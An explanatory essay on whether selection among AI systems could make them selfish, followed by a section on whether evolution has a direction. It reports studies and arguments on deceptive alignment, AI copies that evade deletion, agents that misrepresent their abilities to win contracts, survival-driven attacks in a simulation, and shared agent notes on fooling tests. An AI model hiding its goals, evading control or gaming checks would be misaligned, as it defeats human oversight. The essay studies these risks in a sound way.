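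The comparison works only where buyers notice failures. A plane crash makes the news, but a company may not discover how hard its bookkeeping program is to remove until it tries. If buyers tested removal before signing a contract, programs that are easier to remove could have the advantage.

An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might also hide the traits they were trying to remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with selfish intentions to hide is already selfish, so the deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. That objection to the evolutionary argument is correct, but a system could also hide a long-term goal so that training won't change it, which is called deceptive alignment. Such a system need not value its own survival. Boudry and Friederich don't rule this out, but they set it aside because natural selection would not be the cause.

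They agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selfish systems would be likely to evolve. But they suspect that even then, very intelligent systems would plan their own successors rather than leave the matter to blind selection.

But selection could continue even if AIs planned their successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers a form of evolution in which the traits of AI systems depend on how well earlier systems designed and spread their descendants. Suppose one AI designs successors that do a job and then shut down, while another designs successors that copy themselves widely. Both have planned carefully, but after a few generations almost every AI will descend from the second.

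### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels distinguish "breeder" conditions, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" conditions, in which selection arises in an open environment and control weakens. They warn that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. In Tierra, for example, a simulated world where small programs compete for memory and processing time, parasites and parasites of those parasites evolved, though nobody had programmed them to cheat.

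Both sides agree that breeding is very different from blind evolution, but they disagree about how close AI development is to blind evolution. One disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better ones produce more versions. Müller and his co-authors think such methods are gradually approaching ecosystem conditions. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still set the coding tests that decide which agents reproduce, and that no agent reproduces on its own.

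Müller and his co-authors also have a general objection to the comparison with farm animals. Farmers select for traits such as milk and meat, which don't affect their ability to control the animals, but AI developers select for intelligence, which might help a system escape. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence, because a chess program can only choose moves. He makes a stronger, broader point that greater ability gives a system better means of escape but doesn't by itself give it a reason to escape.

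They next argue that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, rivals and criminals can copy and modify them, and each will keep different versions. Boudry says most breeding has worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred our crops and dogs without a central plan, and their differing tastes led to many varieties. Varied tastes should also make it less likely that every AI system ends up selfish.

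This is a good answer where tastes differ, but some pressures are the same for everyone. For example, customers who want different things from a bookkeeping program will all put off replacing it if doing so would disrupt payroll.

Boudry makes a similar reply about platforms that select AI systems for keeping people's attention. He compares the platforms to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive for profit. He sees no need to call the product selfish, because the harm came from human intentions. Calling it selfish would be like saying that poodles' genes manipulate us into breeding fluffy dogs. However, poodle owners usually want a fluffy dog, whereas many smokers want to stop. Asking what helps a product spread is more informative when people keep buying it against their own wishes.

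Both sides accept that imperfect control of AI systems that had gone feral would select for resistance. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the institute where Szathmáry works, compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Suppose a million unwanted copies of a program are running, and 100 of them have an inherited difference that helps them hide. Deleting every copy would leave nothing to evolve, but suppose each sweep deletes only 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply back to a million. Ordinary copies start out ahead by 9,999 to 1. Each sweep multiplies the ratio of hidden to ordinary copies by 50, so after three sweeps the hidden copies outnumber the rest by about 12 to 1.

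Boudry expects the result to be an arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of humanity. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions in a footnote, as an exception, that early humans drove several large animal species to extinction. He adds that feral AI systems would face competition from tame ones, whereas those animals had no such allies against humans.

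Systems that escaped would also start out with the habits that training gave them. The biology review *Getting Back to Nature* reports that domesticated animals and plants return to the wild, even though domestication can make them less suited to life there. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. It is unclear how long an AI system's helpfulness would last after an escape, since software can go through generations much faster than dogs.

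PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's argument as a letter, along with a response. In that response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) report that AI models have already copied themselves in tests. They say this copying isn't yet a result of evolution but makes ecosystem conditions possible.

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of never showing up in 10,000 tests. If the system then does a million tasks a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits. That is true, but an AI system can do far more tasks than an animal, so a rare fault has more chances to appear.

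His other reply concerns deception. A moth's genes spread because its wings fool birds, but Boudry argues that the future spread of a language model in use doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This may be true of a single conversation, but not of the whole process that produces models. Training on people's ratings can make a model more likely to give false answers that people like, and a company may also keep the version its users like best. Both can spread a habit of pleasing people, which is still far from a drive to survive.

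The exchange ended with a disagreement about precaution. Müller and his co-authors want regulators to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this ignores what people lose by going without a technology, and cites the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

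Mathematical models can't yet settle the disagreement about how close the danger is. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives each line of AI systems an inherited probability of doing what people want rather than acting for itself, and calculates which lines grow fastest. A line can outgrow others without its systems thinking about survival. But according to the paper, the companies that build AI may influence selection in ways the model leaves out, and several of the model's quantities are hard to estimate.

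### A market that rewarded silence

Selfishness may be the wrong thing to look for. The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao called their 2026 paper on the subject *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. An experiment with a simulated market shows one way selection could do harm without producing a selfish agent.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, used groups of 20 agents, all running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same difficult sum, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. The market worked as follows:

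1. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for every answer, right or wrong.
2. In one version of the market, a wrong answer costs 500. In another, errors are free but each *token* that the agent writes, a word or piece of a word, costs 1.
3. Agents whose balance falls below zero go bankrupt and leave.
4. A new agent replaces each bankrupt one. Its prompt is a rewritten version of one belonging to one of the five most profitable survivors.

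A language model did the rewriting, with instructions to vary the prompt but no information about what the market rewarded. The agents didn't know either, because nobody told them about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

The researchers also ran a neutral version without any money, in which two agents chosen at random left each round and random parents supplied the new prompts. They ran each version ten times:

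| Market | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The payments explain most of this. Where the market fined errors, each wrong answer cost an agent a net 400, so it had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. An agent that was right 37 per cent of the time lost an average of 215 a round. Where the market charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens a round lost 209 each time and went bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent that wrote fewer than 100 tokens a round could stay in business indefinitely, even if all its answers were wrong.

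Accuracy collapsed in the second market although nothing there penalised it. The model multiplies better when it writes out its working, so agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Biologists call such traits *correlated*, because selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and number of tokens was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral version, so it came from the model rather than from selection.

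Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, from 38 to 67 per cent, which suggests that rewriting a prompt may tend to make it more thorough even without selection. With only ten runs, that rise could be due to chance, but it means that the whole improvement in the market that fined errors can't be attributed to selection. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the increase in tokens where errors were fined, which didn't differ reliably from the neutral result.

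Selection was strongest where tokens cost money. In eight of those ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. In the neutral version, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lines survived, so drift alone removed about two thirds of them.

The surviving prompts from the market that fined errors included advice to double-check calculations, while the other market produced "You are a silent calculator". On the selection view, the function of that line is to save tokens. If their market suddenly began fining errors, the silent calculators would keep answering immediately, and most would soon be bankrupt. This would show that they were not trying to avoid bankruptcy, though an observer who saw only the survivors might conclude that they were.

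This was a simple market with one model and one kind of task, and it paid even for wrong answers. Real customers who checked the sums would switch to another seller. The result is more relevant to work that customers can't easily check, such as a long report on a subject they know little about. In that case, a seller who cut costs could spread a less reliable agent without knowing it.

Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid against one another for contracts. The agents came to misrepresent what they could do and won more contracts as a result. Their behaviour changed because they reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions, which is closer to learning than to selection between agents.

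### Language models that reproduce

The experimenters copied the agents in the market. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied very small language models that take part in their own reproduction. The models ran in a sealed environment without network access. In the first experiments, each model passed on a text from which its offspring developed, and mistakes in the text were the mutations.

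One population of 100 models began with a deliberately poor copier. Only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. Every model got the same amount of computing for reproduction, and offspring that couldn't develop left no descendants. For a few generations, only about a tenth of the population could reproduce. By the sixteenth generation, the rate of exact copying had risen to 92 per cent. All 88 models that could reproduce carried the same two mutations, both of which improved copying.

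So selection can favour better copying without any model having that as its goal, but whether it does depends on the selection criterion. In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents by how little work they needed to develop. A mutation produced a model that did hardly any of the work needed to make a copy, so it scored extremely well. In generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

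The survival view does not easily explain this case. The successful mutant was the fittest by the criterion used to choose parents, but it could not leave grandchildren. Selection on one criterion can destroy a lineage, much as selection among the simulated animals by the sea sometimes wiped out their population.

Hintze then followed single lines of descent to see how content that didn't affect reproduction changed. One line carried a short story, which after 300 steps had lost its title and shrunk from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. Another carried 100 facts. After 300 steps, 26 of them had changed, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. In a third line, Hintze selected only for skill at a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. The score rose from about chance to perfect in 107 steps, but parts of the copying process deteriorated. One early mutation doubled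 the resources used for each copy, and nothing selected against this waste.

If a helpful AI went feral and helping people didn't make its descendants more likely to be copied, their helpfulness might decay as the story did. It might persist if people gave computing power to the helpful ones. The comparison is loose, since the story was a string of letters and a model's helpfulness is spread across many weights.

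In another set of experiments, the models passed on their weights directly, with random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Their average score on the block game rose from 50 to between 57 and 60 per cent, then stopped rising. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations built up faster than selection could remove them.

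Twelve populations at that rate survived in a different way, by losing the ability to mutate. Models that made exact copies never produced a child with a new fatal error, so their descendants took over, but they could no longer improve at the game or anything else. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies no chance to reproduce, and all 80 populations in that test died out.

A large language model that copies its own file exactly can likewise multiply, but its copies don't differ, so selection can't favour one over another. If two different models copied themselves exactly, one might displace the other, and then evolution would stop. This limits what we can infer from the tests in which models copied themselves. Such copying can still do harm, as computer viruses do even though most of them don't evolve.

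Hintze also tested whether a real language model, one of the smallest available, could train a successor on its own output. The successor learned to pass on the text for reproduction almost perfectly, but on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning it kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Hintze estimates that making 100 somewhat better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Large models are therefore unlikely to evolve this way soon. Tiny models bred for a narrow purpose would take much less computing, and Hintze thinks they deserve more attention.

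### Survival behaviour learned from people

AI systems may act to preserve themselves even if nobody has selected them for it. Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a model of a society living off limited resources. The agents used up energy and died when it ran out. They could gather more, share it, reproduce or attack one another, and nobody told them to survive.

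Agents shared energy and reproduced when it was plentiful, but when it was very scarce, agents running some of the strongest models attacked others more than 80 per cent of the time. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of deadly poison, and the share that complied fell from 100 to 33 per cent.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute these habits to the models' training on human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. Boudry explains apparently deceptive models in a similar way, but concludes that they are only continuing a story, so a model placed in a tale about a dangerous robot will write what such a robot would do. The simulation can't easily separate these explanations, because an agent told it can die is already in something like a survival story. A better test would put a model at risk of replacement during ordinary office work,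 with no mention of death or danger.

Either way, selection among AI systems didn't produce the self-preserving behaviour. Natural selection shaped the people who wrote the text the models learned from. If AI systems started to compete for survival, self-preservation might not have to arise through mutation, because some systems would already behave that way in the right circumstances.

### Notes and prompts that evolve

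Hendrycks and Boudry mostly discuss whole AI systems, but selection could also act on smaller things, such as the notes, prompts and tools that agents pass to one another.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking the whole arrangement in which a model works, and not only the model. In another letter to PNAS, they list five properties that together could turn a system into a lineage. The email company's coding agents, with their shared memory, would have some of them:

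| Property | The company's agents |
|---|---|
| They start new copies of themselves | No, the company starts every copy |
| Prompts, memories or tools persist and pass on | Yes, later copies read the notes |
| Something alters what passes on | Yes, agents rewrite and combine notes |
| Some variants do better than others | Yes, agents keep notes that help code pass tests |
| They can act on the outside world | Partly, they can change and run the filter's code |

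The notes in this company could evolve even though the agents can't reproduce. A note that explained how to fool a test might last for months and appear in many versions, while the company replaced the agents that wrote it. Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and tools. With such records, the company could trace the trick back to the first note that described it and delete every version.

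## When an evolving system has a direction

Records of descent would show the email company how its agents' notes had changed. To predict how the notes will change next, it would need a quantity that reliably rises or falls as they evolve.

### A quantity that never falls

Mathematically, a system has a direction if some quantity V that depends only on its present state rises along the system's path and never falls, or falls and never rises. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *Lyapunov function*, after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who used the idea in 1892 to study whether moving systems settle down.

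V has to depend on the system's state. Otherwise every system would pass the test, because its age always rises. V also has to be chosen in advance, because anyone who searches through enough quantities afterwards will find one that happened to go up.

Once V has risen, the system can't return to any state it was in before the rise. So a system that repeats the same cycle of states has no direction, whichever quantity we choose as V. Where chance plays a part, we can use the weaker test of whether V rises on average.

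Gradient descent passes the strict test in its ideal form, with infinitely small steps. The parameters θ then move at the rate dθ/dt = −∇L, where ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss L. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −|∇L|² ≤ 0.

|∇L|² is the sum of the squared slopes, which can't be negative. With two parameters whose slopes are 3 and −4, for example, the loss falls at a rate of 9 + 16 = 25. It stops falling only where every slope is zero.

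This fixes the direction of the loss but not of the parameters. Suppose two words always appear together in the spam filter's training messages, so that only the sum of their weights a and b affects the loss. If the best sum is 3, a simple version of the loss is ½(a + b − 3)². Training moves both weights by the same amount:

| Starting weights (a, b) | Final weights (a, b) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 4.5 to 0 |
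| 2, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 | 0.5 to 0 |
| 0, 4 | −0.5, 3.5 | 0.5 to 0 |

The loss falls to zero in every case, but *a* rises in the first two and falls in the third. So knowing that training lowers the loss isn't enough to predict which way *a* will move.

Real training uses finite steps, which can overshoot, and random batches of examples, which add noise. The direction is also specific to one objective. When the company retrains its filter on new labels, it replaces L with a different function, and this year's lowest loss may well be higher than last year's.

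### Fisher's theorem and the Price equation

Natural selection seems to have a similar quantity, average fitness. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection: the rate at which selection increases a population's average fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. *Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. For types that breed true and reproduce in separate generations, the theorem becomes

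Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄,

where w is the fitness of a type, w̄ is the average fitness and Δw̄ is its change in one generation. Suppose a population has equal numbers of two types, with fitness 1.0 and 1.2:

1. The average fitness is 1.100.
2. Each type is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance is 0.01.
3. After one generation, the shares are 0.5 × 1.0/1.1 = 45.5 per cent and 0.5 × 1.2/1.1 = 54.5 per cent.
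4. The new average is 1.109. It has risen by 0.009, which is 0.01 divided by 1.1.

A variance, like a sum of squared slopes, can't be negative, so average fitness should never fall. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, by which the disorder, or *entropy*, of an isolated system never decreases.

The comparison leaves something out, as an equation that George Price published in 1970 makes clear. For any measurable trait z,

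w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if fitter individuals tend to have more of the trait. The second term, E(wΔz), is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, with each parent weighted by its fitness. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance is the variance in fitness. If offspring also have the same fitness as their parents, the second term is zero, and Price's equation reduces to the formula above.

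If the climate worsens so that every offspring's fitness is 0.02 lower than its parent's, the second term is 1.1 × −0.02 = −0.022, which outweighs the variance of 0.01. Average fitness falls from 1.100 to 1.089, even though selection is working as before.

Price argued in 1972 that Fisher's theorem was only meant to cover the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes directly. Fisher counted everything else, including tougher competitors, as a deterioration of the environment. On this reading the theorem is true, but it doesn't imply that average fitness will rise. In the forest, for example, taller trees spread but ended up with fewer seeds each.

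Price's equation is true of any population, because it only divides a change into two parts. It gives a prediction only when we know both parts in advance. In a steady environment with faithful copying, we can ignore the second part and expect fitness to rise.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Competition can leave evolution without a direction, even in a steady climate. For example, three types of organism might compete like the moves in rock-paper-scissors. Each type's growth rate is the share of the population it beats minus the share that beats it.

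Suppose the population is 50 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors. Rock's growth rate is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper's is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and scissors' is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Paper spreads, which raises scissors' growth rate. Scissors then spreads, which raises rock's, and eventually the population returns to its starting proportions.

Every type is always being replaced by a better competitor, but the average growth rate stays at 0 because every win is another competitor's loss. Fisher's theorem still holds in Price's sense. The variance in fitness at the start is 0.04, so selection raises average fitness at a rate of 0.04, while the change in the mix of competitors lowers it at the same rate. The product of the three shares stays at 0.03, which keeps the population on its loop.

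Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively found such a cycle among side-blotched lizards in California in the 1990s. Orange-throated males take females from blue-throated males, and yellow-throated males sneak into the orange males' large territories. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to keep the yellow males out. Over about six years, the most common throat colour went from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue.

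Two programs that train against each other can also go in circles. Suppose a spammer's program adjusts a number x to lower the product xy, while the filter adjusts a number y to raise it. If each follows its own slope, then dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, so x² + y² stays constant and the pair moves round a circle for ever, without lasting progress by either program.

DeepMind's engineers faced this problem with AlphaStar, a 2019 program that learned the strategy game StarCraft II partly by playing against versions of itself. A version that beats its predecessor may lose to an older one, so the engineers kept old versions as opponents. The email company could similarly test each new filter on an archive of old spam. If the filter catches this month's tricks but misses those of two years ago, the company has only shown that it is keeping up with current spam.

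### Drift and uneven mutation

Chance can prevent fitness from rising even when a fitter type appears. A new mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring than their rivals has only about a 2 per cent chance of taking over a large population, because its first few carriers will probably die out by chance.

The effect of luck depends on population size (N) and the strength of selection (s). *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* (2025) models a trait that has a best value. As N × s falls below 1, the trait's average moves towards the value mutation alone would produce, even if that is far from the best. An advantage of 0.1 per cent gives an N × s of 100 in a population of 100,000, but only 0.1 in a population of 100.

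Mutation is also biased, in that some changes arise more often than others. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) notes that in computer simulations a strong enough bias can cause an inferior form to take over. An evolving system may therefore have a direction that comes mostly from how often each variant arises, with little influence from selection.

Even drift has a direction. In the simulated market where chance alone decided which agents left, the number of founding lines with living descendants could only fall. This decline passes the strict test, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how the surviving agents behave.

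### Has life become more complex?

Complexity is the best-known candidate for a direction in the history of life. The most complex organisms today exceed any that lived three billion years ago on measures such as the number of cell types. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026) reports that several such measures have risen, but that biologists don't agree on why.

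In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained how life could become more complex without any tendency towards complexity. He compared it to a drunk staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunk is equally likely to lurch either way, but he can't go through the wall, so he eventually ends up in the gutter. Gould thought that life began at a similar limit, because nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live independently. As lineages changed at random from that starting point, some would become more complex.

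In a simple model, a large number of lineages start at complexity 0. At each step, every lineage moves up or down one level at random, except that a lineage at 0 stays there instead of moving down. The average complexity is about 7.5 after 100 steps and about 15.5 after 400, but the most common level is still 0. Average complexity therefore has a direction, even though a lineage above 0 is equally likely to move up or down at each step.

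In 1994 McShea proposed a way to tell this kind of trend from one with a real upward push, which was to look at lineages far from the wall. If complex lineages give rise to simpler descendants about as often as to more complex ones, nothing is pushing them up. The persistence of bacteria fits Gould's account, and so do tapeworms, which have lost their ancestors' gut and many of their senses. But the evidence on complexity in general is thin, and McShea's own verdict was that "Something may be increasing" (quoted in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, 2000).

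That paper argues for a real push towards complexity, but measures complexity differently, as the amount of information a genome stores about its environment. It says selection in a fixed environment must increase this information, because mutations that lose useful information reduce fitness and tend to disappear, while those that add it tend to spread. The argument is sound if the environment stays fixed. Gould's example of the woolly mammoth shows why that condition matters. Elephants that moved into a cooling climate became hairy, and if the climate had warmed again, selection would have favoured losing the hair.

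### Variety without selection

In their 2010 book *Biology's First Law*, McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed that variety tends to grow when nothing prevents it. They called this the *zero-force evolutionary law* and illustrated it with a new picket fence. The pickets start out identical, but each one chips, stains and warps in its own way, so the fence becomes more varied without anyone intending it.

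Suppose an animal has two legs of equal length, and in each generation each leg's length randomly rises or falls by 1 micrometre, independently of the other. The average squared difference between the lengths then rises by 2 square micrometres every generation. After 100 generations it is 200, so the legs typically differ by about 14 micrometres. McShea and Brandon count differences between parts of an organism as complexity, and differences between organisms as diversity.

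The growth in complexity follows from the assumption that the changes are independent, and how often that holds is an open question. Selection will keep the legs equal if animals with uneven legs walk badly, and the legs will change together if the same genes control both. An animal with one damaged leg would also count as more complex than an undamaged one, because "complexity" here has nothing to do with how well the animal works.

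In the 2012 paper *Puzzles for ZFEL*, Martin Barrett and colleagues objected that random mutation is itself a cause of change. They proposed the opposite law, that diversity and complexity stay the same when no evolutionary causes are acting. This is partly a dispute about which state to treat as the baseline. But drift is a problem for any simple law of growing variety, because it makes populations that can't interbreed more different from one another while removing variety within each.

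Variety that arises by accident can also become permanent. In *constructive neutral evolution*, a useless part appears, other parts come to depend on it, and the organism can no longer do without it. McShea compares this to an office that hires the boss's nephew for no good reason. The nephew starts doing odd jobs because he can, and eventually nobody else knows how to do them. Because this dependence is hard to reverse, complexity can increase even where simpler organisms would do just as well.

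### Convergence and the replayed tape

Gould also argued in 1989 that if we could "replay the tape" of life from the beginning, the results would be completely different. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that separate lineages repeatedly evolve similar features. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with lenses, and sabre-toothed predators evolved among both marsupials and cats. He concluded that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

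Lists of convergences show that some solutions are easy to reach, but they leave out the lineages that faced the same problem and solved it differently or not at all. Ernst Mayr took the opposite view from Conway Morris about intelligence. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025), he asked why the kind of intelligence that leads to civilisation had arisen only once if intelligence was so useful.

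In 1988 Richard Lenski and colleagues began repeating a short stretch of evolution in parallel by putting bacteria from a single ancestor into 12 flasks with a little sugar. They have frozen samples ever since, so they can revive an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. All 12 populations became fitter. After 50,000 generations, they grew about 70 per cent faster than the ancestor in these contests.

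Only one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen was present, after about 31,500 generations, though every flask had contained citrate from the start. When the team restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population, the ability reappeared only from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later, apparently because earlier mutations had made it more likely to evolve.

The experiment supports both sides. Fitness had a direction because conditions in the flasks stayed the same and Lenski's team measured fitness against a fixed ancestor. It was much harder to predict what the bacteria would become, just as it was hard to predict the weights a and b in the filter.

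McShea argued in 2023 that most trends like these probably make whole lineages goal-directed, at least weakly. His main example is the white-throated rail, a bird that flew from Madagascar to the island of Aldabra. With no predators there, its descendants lost the ability to fly, and they died out when the sea covered the island. After the island re-emerged, the same species arrived again and again lost the ability to fly. McShea regards the island's ecology as a field that guides the lineage, as sound guides a torpedo.

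He adds that no such trend is inevitable, and that some trends have no goal. A trend away from a limit counts as goal-directed if the limit is physical, as a limit on how small a bird can be might be, but not if it is only mathematical, as when an organism can't have fewer than one type of cell. The two trends could still follow exactly the same path, with lineages changing at random once they are away from the limit, so it seems better to say that both have a direction on average. The rail is a stronger case, although its direction is a predictable response to islands without predators, and the same lineage would presumably have remained able to fly on an island full of cats.

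### Does energy give evolution a direction?

Some scientists have looked for a direction in physics, where it might apply to anything that changes. Annila and Kuismanen (2009), in *Natural hierarchy emerges from energy dispersal*, propose that evolution is a way of levelling out differences in energy. Their argument has the same form as the one for gradient descent:

1. A difference in energy drives a flow, as a difference in temperature drives heat.
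2. Each flow is proportional to the difference that drives it, with a positive constant r.
3. The entropy that each flow produces is the flow times the difference, which comes to r × (difference)².
4. Squares can't be negative, so total entropy never falls.

Given the assumption in step 2, this is a real direction. Annila and Kuismanen go further and argue that natural selection keeps the systems that disperse energy fastest. This doesn't follow, because a sum can be positive without being as large as possible. A forest fire disperses energy far faster than a living forest, but forests last longer. Annila and Kuismanen reply, in effect, that selection doesn't favour simply squandering energy, since using it to build new structures can open up new sources. That is reasonable, but it means that either fast or slow dispersal would fit the theory. They accept that the detailed course of evolution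 is unpredictable.

The physicist Jeremy England took a more careful route. In 2013 he started from an established result about systems in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature. The more heat a change releases, the less likely it is to reverse:

P(change)/P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT).

Q is the heat released, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A change that releases 3kT of heat is about 20 times as likely as its reverse.

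England used this to derive that a replicator that grows at rate g and falls apart at rate δ must release at least kT × ln(g/δ) of heat per copy, leaving aside any change in the replicator's own entropy. His example was an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour and takes about four years to fall apart. Four years is roughly 35,000 hours, and ln 35,000 is 10.5, so making each copy must release at least 10.5kT of heat.

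This sets a minimum but does not imply a direction. A more fragile molecule could copy itself just as fast while dissipating less energy, and the derivation does not imply that replicators will appear. In 2015 England added the conjecture he is known for, *dissipative adaptation*. He proposed that when an outside source such as light keeps driving a collection of particles, they should tend to end up in arrangements that absorbed and released a lot of energy as they formed, because those steps are the hardest to undo. Over time, the particles may look as if they had adapted to the source.

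The word "tend" is the weak point. Releasing heat makes a step hard to reverse, but how often the step happens depends on the barriers in its way, which may have nothing to do with heat. In 2018 the physicists Marco Baiesi and Christian Maes gave examples of biological machinery that works worse when it releases more energy, including the molecular motors that carry loads inside cells.

England's later work also moved away from dissipation as a guide to how systems evolve. In 2021 he, Pavel Chvykov and colleagues proposed that driven systems spend most of their time in arrangements where the driving force shakes them about least. They tested this on small robots that flap their arms inside a ring, and the robots settled into orderly patterns of movement that the theory predicted. The pattern depended on how the robots moved their arms, so the theory predicts an outcome for each system but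 does not include a single quantity that rises in all of them.

### The law of increasing functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Wong, Cleland, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues propose that stars, minerals and living things all evolve in the same sense. Each consists of many parts that can combine in a huge number of ways, some process keeps producing new combinations, and some combinations last longer than others.

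Their measure is *functional information*, which the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003. It depends on how rare a given level of performance is:

I = −log₂ F,

where F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform a chosen function at least that well. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible RNA molecules ten letters long. If 1,024 of them can grip a certain target at least as well as the one in a test tube, that molecule has 10 bits of functional information. If selection then produces a better one that only 16 can match, the figure rises to 16 bits. The maximum, for a molecule that no other can match, is 20.

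Under the proposed law, a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. For a fixed function, this nearly follows from the definition of functional information, because selection keeps better performers, which are usually rarer. Szostak found this increase in RNA molecules over successive rounds of selection, and he and Hazen later found it in evolving computer programs.

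Wong and his co-authors conjecture that the same law covers the whole universe. They point out that the first minerals, of which there were about 20, condensed around ageing stars, and that Earth now has more than 5,900. They treat persistence as the most basic function and suggest that selection also favours the ability to produce new functions. They think the law is compatible with the second law of thermodynamics but may not follow from it.

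The increase for minerals may be less impressive than it sounds, since Wong and colleagues allow functional information to rise because the number of possible arrangements has grown. If RNA molecules became one letter longer and still only 16 could bind the target equally well, functional information would rise from 16 to 18 bits without any molecule binding better.

Rock-paper-scissors raises another difficulty. New competitors keep winning, but the function they succeed at is beating whichever type is currently common, and the common type changes as they spread. Wong and colleagues expect they can extend their formula to include the environment. They would then face the same problem as anyone who thinks Fisher's theorem guarantees progress.

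### What the critics say

In a 2024 letter to PNAS, which had published the proposal, the biologist Root-Bernstein denied that evolution is driven by or towards increasing information and complexity. In the title of its response, *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, the team said that increasing complexity "allows for the pervasiveness of low-complexity entities". The team had already argued that an organism may lose some functions while it gets better at the one under selection. By that argument, the tapeworm isn't a counterexample, but we can't use a law that fits both growing and shrinking complexity to predict which will happen.

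Lynch (2025) is much harsher in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, accusing the law's proponents of ignoring a century of work in evolutionary biology. According to the extracts in Why Evolution Is True's *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025), he objects that no evidence shows natural selection relentlessly favours complexity, and that the law lacks useful definitions of function or information. He argues that complex cells evolved where populations were small and selection was too weak to remove unnecessary parts. Cells with a nucleus, for example, have more complicated machinery for making proteins than bacteria do, but it is no faster or more accurate.

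If Lynch is right, some of the complexity that the law is supposed to explain grew because selection was failing. That is a serious objection to treating complexity as evidence of selection for function, but a weaker one to the narrow version of the law, which concerns only functions that selection favours. Jerry Coyne, the biologist who writes the blog, agrees with most of the criticism but thinks Lynch is wrong to say that only a few lineages have become more complex, since most multicellular organisms have.

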